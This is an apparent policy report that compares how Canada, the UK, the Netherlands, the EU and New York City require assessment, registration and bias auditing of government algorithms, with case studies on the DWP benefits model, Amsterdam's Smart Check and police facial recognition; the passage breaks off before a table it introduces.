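The Treasury Board amended the directive on 24 June 2025, after its fourth review. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* says the changes strengthened testing, monitoring and senior officials' accountability. The Secretariat also added more detailed questions to the assessment and gave officials more space to explain impacts. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada.

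An earlier draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), added accuracy and human rights to the things departments must test for. Departments would also have to record complaints, unexpected impacts and every time a person overrode the system, then use those records to fix problems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists accuracy testing among the directive's requirements at every level, so the accuracy requirement seems to have survived.

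The record of overrides could justify an investigation even before anyone ran a formal bias test, for example if officers overturned 2% of a system's decisions about one group and 9% of those about another. But the draft didn't require departments to publish the numbers.

The draft also required a senior official to approve a summary of how the system is "fair, effective, transparent" and send it to the Secretariat before launch. The Secretariat's current instructions mention a second reporting requirement that was not in the 2023 directive, probably this one. A named official who has to vouch for a system's fairness may take the question more seriously. But the summary is another assurance claim, and the draft didn't say what evidence would show it to be wrong.

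### Missing assessments

Departments were very slow to start publishing assessments. Borthwick (2021) wrote in *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* that departments had submitted one assessment by February 2021, and that National Defence had reportedly gone ahead with a system without completing an assessment. By spring 2024 departments had published 18, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. In August 2024, World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* counted 22, nearly half of them from IRCC. More have followed, including one in August 2025 for the facial recognition that IRCC uses on passport applications.

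Whether 22 is a low number depends on how many systems needed an assessment, and until November 2025 there was no official list to compare it with. That month the government published its first AI Register, which *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed in full. The register contained 409 systems from 42 of the more than 200 organisations in the federal government. About 39% of the systems, or roughly 160, were in production.

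The two counts are more than a year apart, and 86% of the registered systems are for internal use, such as chatbots that summarise documents. Many of those don't help to decide anything about a person, so the gap between the counts doesn't mean that about 140 assessments are missing. Other systems clearly might help with such decisions. For example, the border agency has a tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods and draws on 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system in the register.

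The government built this first version from existing documents, including published assessments and answers to parliamentary questions, and calls it a "minimum viable product". The fields that Das and colleagues list include each system's purpose, users, status, vendor, data sources and results. Organisations often use the results field for what they hope to achieve, such as "reducing workload". Many entries describe tasks in which errors are likely but never mention errors. The register would be much more useful for finding missing assessments if it also had a field for whether the directive applies and why, and another for a link to the assessment.

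The reasons matter because departments can dispute whether the rules cover a tool. Since 2018, IRCC officers have used Chinook, a tool that condenses visa applications. Immigration lawyers complained that officers were relying on the condensed version and issuing generic refusals. IRCC says Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, isn't AI and makes no decisions. However, the directive covers "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgment" of a human decision-maker. A tool that only rearranges a file may not assist anyone's judgement in that sense. But if it affects which documents an officer reads, the lawyers have a good argument that it does.

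### Consequences in Canada

Under the directive's 2023 text, the Treasury Board could respond to a breach with any measure it considered appropriate and the Financial Administration Act allowed. That power is broad, but a department could learn very little from it about what would happen if it skipped an assessment. The 2024 draft removed the section on consequences, although the underlying powers come from the Act. No department or official is publicly known to have faced a sanction under the directive.

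In a legal analysis of the directive, Mabkhout notes that instruments of this kind lack a truly binding legal status. They guide how the government uses its discretion. Someone refused a visa can challenge the refusal, but a missing bias test would not necessarily help their case.

The Secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer oversees compliance and also helps departments complete the questionnaire. Under the federal AI strategy, a planned AI Centre of Expertise will similarly both promote the use of AI and monitor compliance. Combining these roles has practical advantages, because the people who help with assessments know which systems are coming. But an office that wants departments to keep asking for advice may be reluctant to punish them.

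In 2022, people consulted on Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making asked for stronger oversight, including a public register and better assessments, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM*. The register took three years, and the themes of the next review, in the Government of Canada's *Quatrième examen de la Directive sur la prise de décision automatisée* (2025), still included monitoring whether departments follow the policy and reducing the number of organisations exempt from it.

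### The UK's recording standard

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies fill in and publish to describe a tool. The UK has no equivalent of Canada's score. The government introduced the standard in 2021 and announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to use it, as a policy requirement, not a legal one. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly.

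A short first part explains the tool to a general reader. The longer second part has fields on:

- who is responsible for the tool and who supplied it
- why the body chose it
- how staff use the output, and how people can appeal
- the data and the model, including its performance
- risks, mitigations and any impact assessments.

These fields tend to produce claims that someone could contradict, such as the Department for Work and Pensions' statement that a human always decides on benefit advances. But the template does not require bodies to report differences between groups. The department published its referral ratios in a separate fairness assessment, and another body could complete its record without calculating such ratios.

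Compliance was poor at first. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, criticised the slow progress, noting that there were only 33 records in January. Departments have added more since then. As in Canada, a count of records is hard to judge without a list of the tools that ought to have one. The government could publish a list of the tools it considers out of scope, with a sentence explaining each exclusion.

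No independent body tests the answers before publication, and a department faces no fine for leaving a tool out. The main deterrent is embarrassment in front of MPs or the press, which has some effect on a large department with a controversial system but probably much less on a small agency with little-known software.

### The Dutch register and human rights assessment

The Dutch government opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, where ministries, municipalities and other public bodies describe the algorithms they use. Each body decides what to enter, and no general law penalizes omissions. As with the British register, a reader who can't find a system therefore can't tell whether it doesn't exist or wasn't registered.

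In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks central government on behalf of parliament, asked 70 organisations about their AI. They reported 433 systems, only 5% of which were in the public register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using. Some of the 433 were experiments or minor office tools. The organisations supplied the figures themselves, so the true number may have been higher. Still, the survey is much better evidence about compliance than a count of register entries, because it includes unregistered systems.

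Researchers at Utrecht University developed the Dutch human rights assessment for the interior ministry in 2021. It differs from Canada's questionnaire in that a team of officials, lawyers and data specialists works through it in discussion and writes down its reasoning. The first three parts cover why the public body wants an algorithm, what data and model it will use, and how staff will act on the output. In the fourth, the team identifies which fundamental rights the algorithm affects, then judges how serious the interference is and whether the purpose justifies it.

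The Dutch assessment has no points, so nobody can change the outcome by finding one more point of mitigation. The team also has to consider whether the government should use the system at all, a question that Canada's scoring can obscure. But two teams could assess the same algorithm and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. "We weighed the rights carefully and found the interference proportionate" is a judgement, and an outsider can at most read the reasoning, if the body publishes it. The assessment also has no general legal force. The best-known defeat of a Dutch government algorithm, the 2020 judgment on the SyRI fraud-detection system, came from a court applying human rights law.

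A public body could make its conclusion easier to test by stating the facts that the conclusion depends on. Suppose a city decides that a fraud model is proportionate because it will reduce home visits to innocent people from 1,000 a year to 400. If the model still leads to 900 such visits a year, the city has lost its main reason for using it.

### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

The EU has put a similar assessment into law. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI, a category that includes systems for deciding who gets public benefits. The duty also applies to private organisations that provide public services, and to some uses in banking and insurance.

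The assessment must describe how the body will use the system, for how long and how often, and which groups of people it is likely to affect. It must also set out the specific risks of harm, the arrangements for human oversight, and what the body will do if harm occurs. It does not have to include test results. The requirement to say how the body will respond to harm is the most promising, although a vague promise to review internal procedures would satisfy it.

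Public bodies were originally due to start in August 2026. The European Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026 (Fazlioglu, *Rewriting the rules of AI*, 2026). The European Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Matheson, *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act*, 2026). Morgan Lewis expected the remaining steps to be complete by 2 August, when the old rules would otherwise have taken effect (*EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations*, 2026).

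The new start date for the uses Article 27 covers is 2 December 2027. Parliament had already backed that date in March, and *Regulatory Watch Wednesday* (2026) reported that month that the member states' governments agreed on the timetable. Article 27 therefore has no enforcement record yet, and nobody knows whether the assessments will be good.

A body will have to send its results to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. On paper, this is a stronger check than anything in Canada or the UK, because the regulator is outside the body and has legal powers. Its effect will depend largely on whether the regulator reads the assessments or only files them. In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), the Spanish consumer federation CECU argues that regulators should examine the assessments before a system causes harm,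 that people should be able to challenge the results, and that public participation will need its own funding.

The Act's fines of up to €15 million apply to a list of duties that doesn't include Article 27, so each country sets its own penalty for a missing assessment. Each country also decides whether and how much its public authorities can be fined. A German ministry and a Greek one that skipped the same assessment could therefore face quite different consequences.

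The 2026 amendments also let organisations use sensitive personal data to test for bias where this is strictly necessary and they have safeguards in place, according to Byrne Wallace Shields' *AI Act Amendments Approved*. That should help agencies that want to compare error rates by ethnicity but have been unsure whether they may use the data. Agencies that would prefer not to make this comparison can no longer use that uncertainty as an excuse.

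Providers who decide that their system isn't high-risk, although it falls in a listed area, will still have to register it. Registration is a useful protection against quiet relabelling, which was hard to trace in the US inventories. But EPR's *European Parliament adopts AI Act simplification position* points out that these providers will give less detail than the original Act required. Outsiders will find it harder to dispute a provider's reasoning if the entry includes very little about what the system does.

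### Do questionnaires make officials think?

None of these regimes requires a department to show that its system is fair. Their defenders would argue that a questionnaire at the start is still useful because it can reveal a problem while it is easy to fix. By the time anyone can measure a disparity, the department has usually paid for the system and trained its staff, so it has strong reasons to keep it. A questionnaire can also reveal problems in small programmes that will never have enough data for a statistical test.

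The Canadian process is well designed for this purpose. The Secretariat tells departments to complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and recommends a team with several kinds of expertise. Officials told the World Privacy Forum that mixed teams produce better assessments, which is plausible, although the officials have an interest in the process.

The visa model offers slightly firmer evidence. The National Research Council's reviewers recommended trying more complex kinds of model, which might have been more accurate, but IRCC kept its decision trees because they were easier to explain. So concerns about accountability affected the system's design. Nobody can tell, though, whether the questionnaire and the review made the difference, or whether IRCC would have chosen decision trees anyway because it expected to defend its decisions in court.

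Das and colleagues found, however, that only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer. An official can complete most of the form by choosing options from a list, which takes less thought than explaining who might be harmed and how. Officials may also reuse text, as US Customs and Border Protection did in its 2024 inventory.

Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, think the most important question is how an organisation responds to the evidence an assessment produces. They were writing about a community-based assessment of a computer vision pilot in San José, California. Researchers should be able to answer the same question for the Canadian assessments by comparing two versions of the form. Departments complete it at the start of the design phase and again just before launch, but they only have to publish the second version,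 so they would need to release the first as well. If most departments had dropped a data source or added an appeal between the two versions, that would be decent evidence that they act on the assessment. If the two versions were nearly always identical, the early round would look like a formality.

The two rounds would also suit a result claim well. In the first, before any test data exist, the department could state which groups it will compare, which error matters most and the largest gap it will accept. In the second, it could report the counts. This would add perhaps five questions to a form that already has 106, and departments would still do the early thinking that defenders of questionnaires value.

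The table compares what each regime demands at present.

| | Canada | UK | Netherlands | EU, Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of disparity required | None | None | None | None |
| Margin required | None | None | None | None |
| Result published | Impact level, answers and peer review findings; bias test results optional | A description of the tool; bias test results optional | Whatever the body enters in the register | A summary of the assessment in an EU database, with policing and migration systems kept from public view |
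| Outside check | Expert chosen by the department, from Level II | None before publication; MPs afterwards | None before publication; Court of Audit afterwards | National regulator receives the results |
| Penalty | Treasury Board may act; no known case | None | None for a missing entry | Set by each country; duty starts in December 2027 |

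## New York's agency reporting and compulsory bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 specifies how to measure a disparity, which none of the Canadian, British, Dutch or EU rules do. It covers automated tools for hiring and promotion, mostly at private companies. A separate law, Local Law 35 of 2022, requires city agencies only to describe the algorithms they use on the public.

### What city agencies report

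Agencies must report their algorithmic tools every year. The list of required information on the NYC Government Publications Portal covers each tool's name, purpose, data and start date, how the agency uses the results, and whether a vendor was involved, but it does not include testing.

NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists 86 tools that 19 agencies reported for 2025, up from 55 tools a year earlier. Another 39 agencies reported having none. To count, a tool must analyse data with methods such as machine learning, help to make decisions, and materially affect the public. Some agencies interpreted this definition broadly, listing Zoom's automatic captions and an image generator that the environmental department used once to make an app icon. The growth in the total is therefore a poor guide to how much consequential AI the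 city uses.

Other entries matter much more. The Administration for Children's Services (ACS), the child-welfare agency, handles about 50,000 investigations a year and can double-check the quality of about 3,000. A model helps choose which ones by predicting which children are most likely to be the subject of a substantiated abuse allegation within two years. ACS reports that it tested the model on 205,241 past observations, but it doesn't report the results. Readers can't tell how many of the children who later came to harm the model had ranked near the top, or whether it was worse at spotting danger for some groups. ACS presumably knows at least the first figure, since there is little other reason to set aside a fifth of the data for testing.

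The Department of Correction's entry for a tool that labels new prisoners as high or low risk of reoffending doesn't mention a test. Another of the department's entries comes close to a checkable claim. It describes a model that forecasts the jail population for each day of the next two years, with a range based on the errors the model made when staff tried it on past data. The department publishes an update every six months. Readers can later check whether the actual population fell inside the range.

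Agencies also decide which tools to report. According to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024), they certify their own submissions, and the technology office can't independently verify all of them. For 2025, for example, the city's housing department reported no tools, yet the Department of Social Services listed a model, built by the housing department, that predicts where landlords are likely to harass tenants. A unit covered by social services' report uses the scores "in collaboration with" the housing department to decide which buildings to visit. The housing department's answer may be correct if it doesn't use the scores itself, but an outsider can't tell whether it does.

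### The comptroller's audits of government AI

In 2023 New York State's comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, published an audit of AI governance at four New York City agencies: the Administration for Children's Services, the police, and the education and buildings departments. It found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches", according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Agencies had to report some of their AI, but the audit found "no rules or guidance on the actual use of AI", as quoted by Smart Cities Dive. City Hall replied that much of the audit concerned the previous administration and that its new central technology office would improve coordination, City & State (2023) reported.

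The comptroller's office checked again and found in August 2026 that the city had only partly carried out each of the office's three recommendations. The unfinished work included monitoring tools for accuracy and bias. Agencies' risk assessments were still voluntary or consultative, so some of the test results missing from the Local Law 35 report may not exist.

The City Council has ordered the creation of an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which will assess agencies' tools and set up a process for public complaints. The office was due by June 2026. Route Fifty reported in September that the city had budgeted for six posts but had announced nothing further. Such an office could ask ACS for the results of its test.

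The state government has had similar problems. In an April 2025 audit, DiNapoli reported that state agencies were using AI with insufficient guidance, including to monitor prisoners' phone calls (Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025)). According to the vendor GLACIS, the state had passed its own law on overseeing government AI, the LOADinG Act, in 2024, so the audit came too early to show whether the Act was working.

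### The impact ratio

Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer or employment agency may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor can't have helped build the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

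The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

Impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) includes a hypothetical example of a résumé-screening tool that selects 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%). Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.979.

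Anyone can redo that calculation, and repeating it for the rest of the example reveals a mistake. The department gives Hispanic applicants a selection rate of 50% and an impact ratio of 0.97. But it lists rates of 43.9% for Hispanic men and 43.2% for Hispanic women, and the overall rate can't be higher than both. Combining the two groups gives 172 selected out of 395, or 43.5%, and an impact ratio of 0.84. The applicants are fictional, so the error does no harm. But employers must publish the number of applicants and the selection rate for each group, so a reader could catch the same kind of error in a real audit, which nobody could do with the ACS entry.

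When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. In the department's other example, a tool rates applicants for "culture fit", and 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men. The impact ratio is 0.33, below the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule. An employer with this result could still comply with Local Law 144 by publishing it, because the law sets no passing score, but other discrimination laws would still apply.

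The department doesn't require a confidence interval either. The 25% represents three women out of 12. In the résumé example, the ratio for Native American women is 0.789, based on seven selected out of 17. If the tool had selected one more of them, it would have been 0.90.

"Our hiring tool passed an independent bias audit" is an empty claim under this law because no tool can fail. The law makes companies publish some numbers, and readers have to decide whether the numbers are good enough. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that news outlets instead described the law as making companies prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist".

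| | Local Law 35 | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | Those that help city agencies make decisions affecting the public | Those that weigh heavily in hiring or promotion |
| Measure | None | Impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by both combined |
| Counts for each group | Not required | Required |
| Date of test | Not required | Required; at most a year old |
| Passing score | None | None |
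| Who vouches for the result | The agency itself | An independent auditor |
| Where readers find it | One citywide report and data set | Each employer's website |

### What a good ratio can hide

A fixed measure can miss a disparity in the decisions employers make. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and nine of them are men, women are one-ninth as likely to get an interview. Gerchick and colleagues likewise criticise the audits for using metrics that don't reflect how employers use the tools.

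An audit can also mislead when applicants don't state their sex or race. The résumé example leaves out 250 such people and reports a ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants. If 22 of the 250 were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, and the rest didn't affect the comparison, the true ratio would be just below 0.80. The department does at least make employers publish how many people the audit left out. Gerchick and colleagues analysed 116 published audits and found that such missing data could often conceal a ratio below the four-fifths threshold.

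Employers may also rely on an audit that pools data from several companies using the same tool, if they contributed their own data or have never used the tool. A company could then post a respectable overall ratio on its website even though the tool's ratio at that company is poor.

### The search for audits at 391 employers

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to find out how many employers were following the law. They drew a random sample of 391 employers, mostly companies that had recently hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for audits and notices to candidates as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers in case the students had missed anything.

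Researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had an audit and 12 had a notice.

The study found no published audit for about 95% of employers, but it can't show how many of them were breaking the law. An employer might not use a hiring tool, or might use one that the law doesn't cover. It might also be unaware of the law, be waiting for an auditor, have posted the audit somewhere obscure, or be hiding a bad result. Only some of these are violations, and an outsider can't tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

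The uncertainty comes largely from how the city defines a covered tool. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. As with the federal principal-basis test, coverage depends on how staff use the output, so two companies could run identical software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' email, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and nobody outside those companies could check whether they were right.

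Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.80. Most hiring tools may really have ratios of at least 0.80, or employers with bad results may have kept them private. Some evidence supports the second explanation. In a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.80, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report showing ratios below 0.80 for two groups. These are recollections and a single case, so they don't show how often employers withhold bad results.

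Employers have a motive to withhold a low ratio. The law's fines go up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, but a low published ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs much more. An employer might reasonably decide that publishing was the bigger risk, especially if it thought a fine was unlikely. The city had brought no enforcement actions by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

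The law may still have changed some behaviour. One company told the researchers that it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped for New York jobs. Whether that helped applicants is unclear, because employers don't have to publish impact ratios for their human recruiters.

Even the audits employers publish are hard to find. The city keeps no central collection, and Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching. They also noticed employers and auditors posting each new audit at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier result. Anyone checking whether a tool had become fairer would have needed a saved copy of the previous year's audit.

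### One problem or seventeen

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged its enforcement ineffective.

The department reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had published the results (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). Some of the 17 might turn out not to be violations, but someone could settle the disagreement by reading the documents, which the federal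 inventories usually don't make possible.

That comparison included only companies that had published something, so it couldn't catch an employer that used a covered tool and never had it audited. Skipping the audit is surely the more serious breach, but the city is less likely to find fault with a company that publishes nothing than with one that publishes a flawed audit.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find the others, and received very few. It told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But when the comptroller's staff made test complaints through 311, the city's general helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. 311 told one caller to complain to the employer. Rejected applicants may not know that software scored them, particularly if the employer broke its duty to tell them. A system like this would probably receive few complaints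 even if violations were common, so the lack of complaints is very weak evidence of compliance.

The department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more help from the city's technology office, and checks on whether companies renew their audits each year. Citing limited resources, it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to look for violations beyond complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential violations fully, although it might look at some. Wright and colleagues had understood that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the comptroller concluded that the department could.

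Little is publicly known about what has changed since. In August 2026, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described tighter enforcement as possible if the department acted on the recommendations. Meanwhile, New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees.

### How much of this applies to agencies

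Local Law 144 made published results checkable, but few were published because employers can decide whether the law covers them and the city waits for complaints before enforcing it. Most of the rules on government AI would give a public agency the same discretion. The housing department's answer of "none" under Local Law 35 is hard to interpret for much the same reason that an employer's missing audit is.

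The low publication rate is less likely to carry over to city agencies. Wright and colleagues studied employers that hire Cornell graduates, and private companies can withhold their records unless a regulator or a court intervenes. The city knows which agencies it has, 58 of them answered the last Local Law 35 survey, and the comptroller can examine their records. Agencies may also worry about lawsuits, but the city could order them to publish anyway. Wright and colleagues describe Local Law 144 as covering city agencies too, though only when those agencies hire or promote their own staff.

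The impact ratio would need adapting. Being selected is good for a job applicant but bad for someone a model picks for a fraud investigation, so an agency would have to state which outcome its ratio counts. The ACS model's worst error is probably to rank a child in danger near the bottom of the list, which a comparison of selection rates wouldn't reveal. A family under investigation also can't choose a different child-welfare agency, whereas job seekers can avoid a company whose tool has a poor ratio.

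The city could combine the better parts of each law by adding test results to the single public data set that Local Law 35 already has, so nobody would have to search through websites. For each consequential tool, it could list the date of the last test, the measure, and the counts for each group, as Local Law 144 requires of employers. The measure would have to vary with the type of decision. For the ACS model, the city might look at children who later suffered abuse and report, by race, the share whose cases the model had ranked high enough for a review.

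## Government claims that were re-tested

Few rules on government AI require agencies to publish their bias test results, so outsiders can rarely compare an assurance with the data behind it. They have done so in a handful of cases, including four involving benefits, policing and tax. In all four, some part of government ran the test, paid for it or supplied the data.

### Universal Credit advances

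While its advances model was still on trial, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) assured MPs that it had carried out an equalities assessment. In the same answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, it said it would not publish the trial results because fraudsters could use them. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that the Public Accounts Committee concluded the department had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", and that the department then promised to publish an analysis of bias.

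In its July 2024 annual report, the department wrote little more than a sentence about the results, which it said "do not present any immediate concerns of discrimination, unfair treatment or detrimental impact" (quoted in Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*).

Public Law Project, a legal charity, then used freedom of information law to obtain an 11-page analysis from February 2024, almost certainly the one the annual report described. The department's analysts had compared claimants by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that they found statistically significant disparities on all four, both in whom the model referred and in how often reviewers confirmed the referrals. The department had blacked out the details, so readers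 could not tell which age groups fared worst or whether disabled people were more or less likely to be wrongly referred.

The annual report was not strictly false, because the analysts had drawn the same conclusion themselves. They wrote that the disparities did not "translate to any immediate concerns". They also acknowledged that there was "no established numerical or statistical benchmark" for deciding when a disparity was within tolerance, in a passage quoted by jmason.ie's *UK benefits AI system found to show bias* (2024). Without a benchmark, no disparity, however large, could contradict the assurance. Giving Parliament the conclusion without the finding of disparities was still misleading.

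The analysts had not tested for unfair treatment by race, sex, sexual orientation or religion. They still said the department had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment" in these areas either, on the grounds that its safeguards apply to everyone.

In January 2025, a month after the analysis became public, the minister Andrew Western made a stronger claim, telling Parliament that the department's equality analysis "found no issues of concern" (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2025). He cited the annual report, which had ruled out only *immediate* concerns. Six months after his statement, the department decided to retrain the model to reduce disparities by age and nationality. It based that decision on newer data, so the decision doesn't prove that Western was wrong in January, but his version is the hardest of the three to defend.

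By July 2025 the department had also published some of the details it had withheld in 2024 to stop people gaming the system, including referral ratios for each age group and for non-UK nationals. The model was still in use the following spring, so publication evidently did not make it unusable. The campaign group Big Brother Watch had meanwhile obtained further internal documents. It reported in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that statistically significant disparities recurred across them, and that the department had gone to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

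In 2026 the department told MPs in a letter that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected (DWP). It added that its wider controls had indirectly prevented much more fraud. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reported that the department would not say whether the savings had covered the model's cost. In July the department's permanent secretary wrote to the committee again about an assessment of the model's effectiveness (DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026)).

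The figure of 7,000 would be far more useful alongside the number of honest people the model flagged. That number would be about 7,000 over those three years if reviewers confirm half of all referrals, and about 63,000 if they confirm one in ten. The department's published ratios compare groups with each other, so they can't be used to tell which estimate is closer.

One of its effectiveness claims also fails a simple check, on one reading. The department says that flagged requests are fraudulent 2.9 times as often as those in a comparison sample, which combines low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions" (DWP). If that means half and half, the ratio could not exceed 2, apart from sampling noise, because half the sample would have the same fraud rate as the flagged requests. The department presumably means that it sampled the same fraction of each kind, or that it weighted the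 results. Outsiders can spot the ambiguity only because the department described its method.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam began work in 2021 on a model to choose which social assistance applications to investigate. According to the Pulitzer Center, city officials believed they could prevent fraud while protecting people's rights, and they followed the best practices experts were then recommending. The model, Smart Check, used 15 data points about each application and was trained on past cases. It labelled an application "research-worthy" or not, and an employee then checked the label.

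The City of Amsterdam wrote in its entry in the Dutch algorithm register that, after a pilot, it would determine whether this way of working was "better for Amsterdam citizens". That sentence gives no measure or margin. But the city had set fairness goals beforehand, so a model that found fraud would still count as a failure if it wrongly flagged some groups more than others.

Early tests found bias, chiefly against applicants with a migration background, and the city revised the model. It then tested the new version on real applications from April to July 2023. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system (Rainforest Journalism Fund). The city had also concluded that the model wasn't effective enough.

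A model corrected on old cases can still fail on new ones. The correction targets the groups that looked worst in the old data, and it can shift mistakes onto people nobody was worried about. New applicants also differ from old ones, and the old cases include only people caseworkers had chosen to investigate. A live pilot is the best way to detect these failures, though it exposes real applicants to the model's mistakes.

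A pilot of a few months can also be large enough to show that a model treats groups unequally but too small to show that it doesn't. Suppose a pilot includes 750 honest men and 750 honest women, and the model wrongly flags 45 of the men (6.0%) and 68 of the women (9.1%). The 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.4 to 5.7 percentage points. That is decent evidence that the model treats women worse, and a city that had promised equal treatment could reasonably stop there. If the rates had been equal, the interval would still have extended more than 2 points on either side of zero, so the city could not have claimed that the gap was below 2 points.

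Outsiders could examine all this because Amsterdam disclosed several versions of the model, and data on how the model had evaluated real applicants, in response to a public records request from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. DWP has released nothing comparable. The comparison is slightly unfair to DWP, since Amsterdam had already abandoned its model and no longer had to worry about anyone gaming it.

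The reporters asked whether a risk model can ever be fair, which one failed pilot can't show. The pilot also doesn't show that Amsterdam's applicants are better off without the model, because caseworkers who choose files by hand have biases too. To find out whether they are, the city would have to measure its caseworkers' wrongful investigations as carefully as it measured the model's.

### Police facial recognition and the Bridges judgment

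South Wales Police had less evidence when it defended its use of live facial recognition in court against a challenge by Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff. The Court of Appeal ruled on the case in August 2020.

The force's evidence on bias came largely from one of its own officers, who reviewed 290 alerts and reported seeing no bias by sex or ethnicity. Among those alerts, 124 of the 188 about men (66%) and 84 of the 102 about women (82%) were false. Many of the false alerts about women involved two people on the watchlist, whose faces the software kept matching to strangers.

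The judges saw that these numbers could not settle the question either way because they covered only people who had triggered an alert. To know whether the software misidentified women more often, the force would have needed to know how many women had walked past the cameras, but it deleted images of passers-by almost immediately to protect their privacy. The manufacturer would not disclose details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality.

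The court held that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their work affects people with protected characteristics. The force had never tried to find out, by itself or through independent testers, whether the software was unacceptably biased. The judges did not find that the software was biased. After Bridges, a British police force can't lawfully rely on not having noticed any bias, but it can meet the duty by making a reasonable effort to check for it, because the judges set no measure of bias or acceptable margin.

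Some police forces still seem to do the minimum. Essex Police wrote in an equality assessment that it had "carefully considered issues regarding bias and algorithmic injustice". Big Brother Watch obtained the document and found it inconsistent and poorly reasoned, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment*. The force's claim is about its process, so critics can dispute only how carefully it considered the issues.

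### What the match threshold does

South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police commissioned tests of their facial recognition software from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, which published the results in 2023. At a match threshold of 0.6, with 10,000 people on the watchlist, the software raised a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000. The Met's claim that performance was "the same" across race and gender was based on results at that threshold and did not hold at lower thresholds.

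Facial recognition software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and the threshold is the lowest score it reports as a match. An invented example shows why results depend heavily on the threshold. Suppose scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve, and scores for group B run half a standard deviation higher than for group A. The table shows how false matches change as the police raise the threshold.

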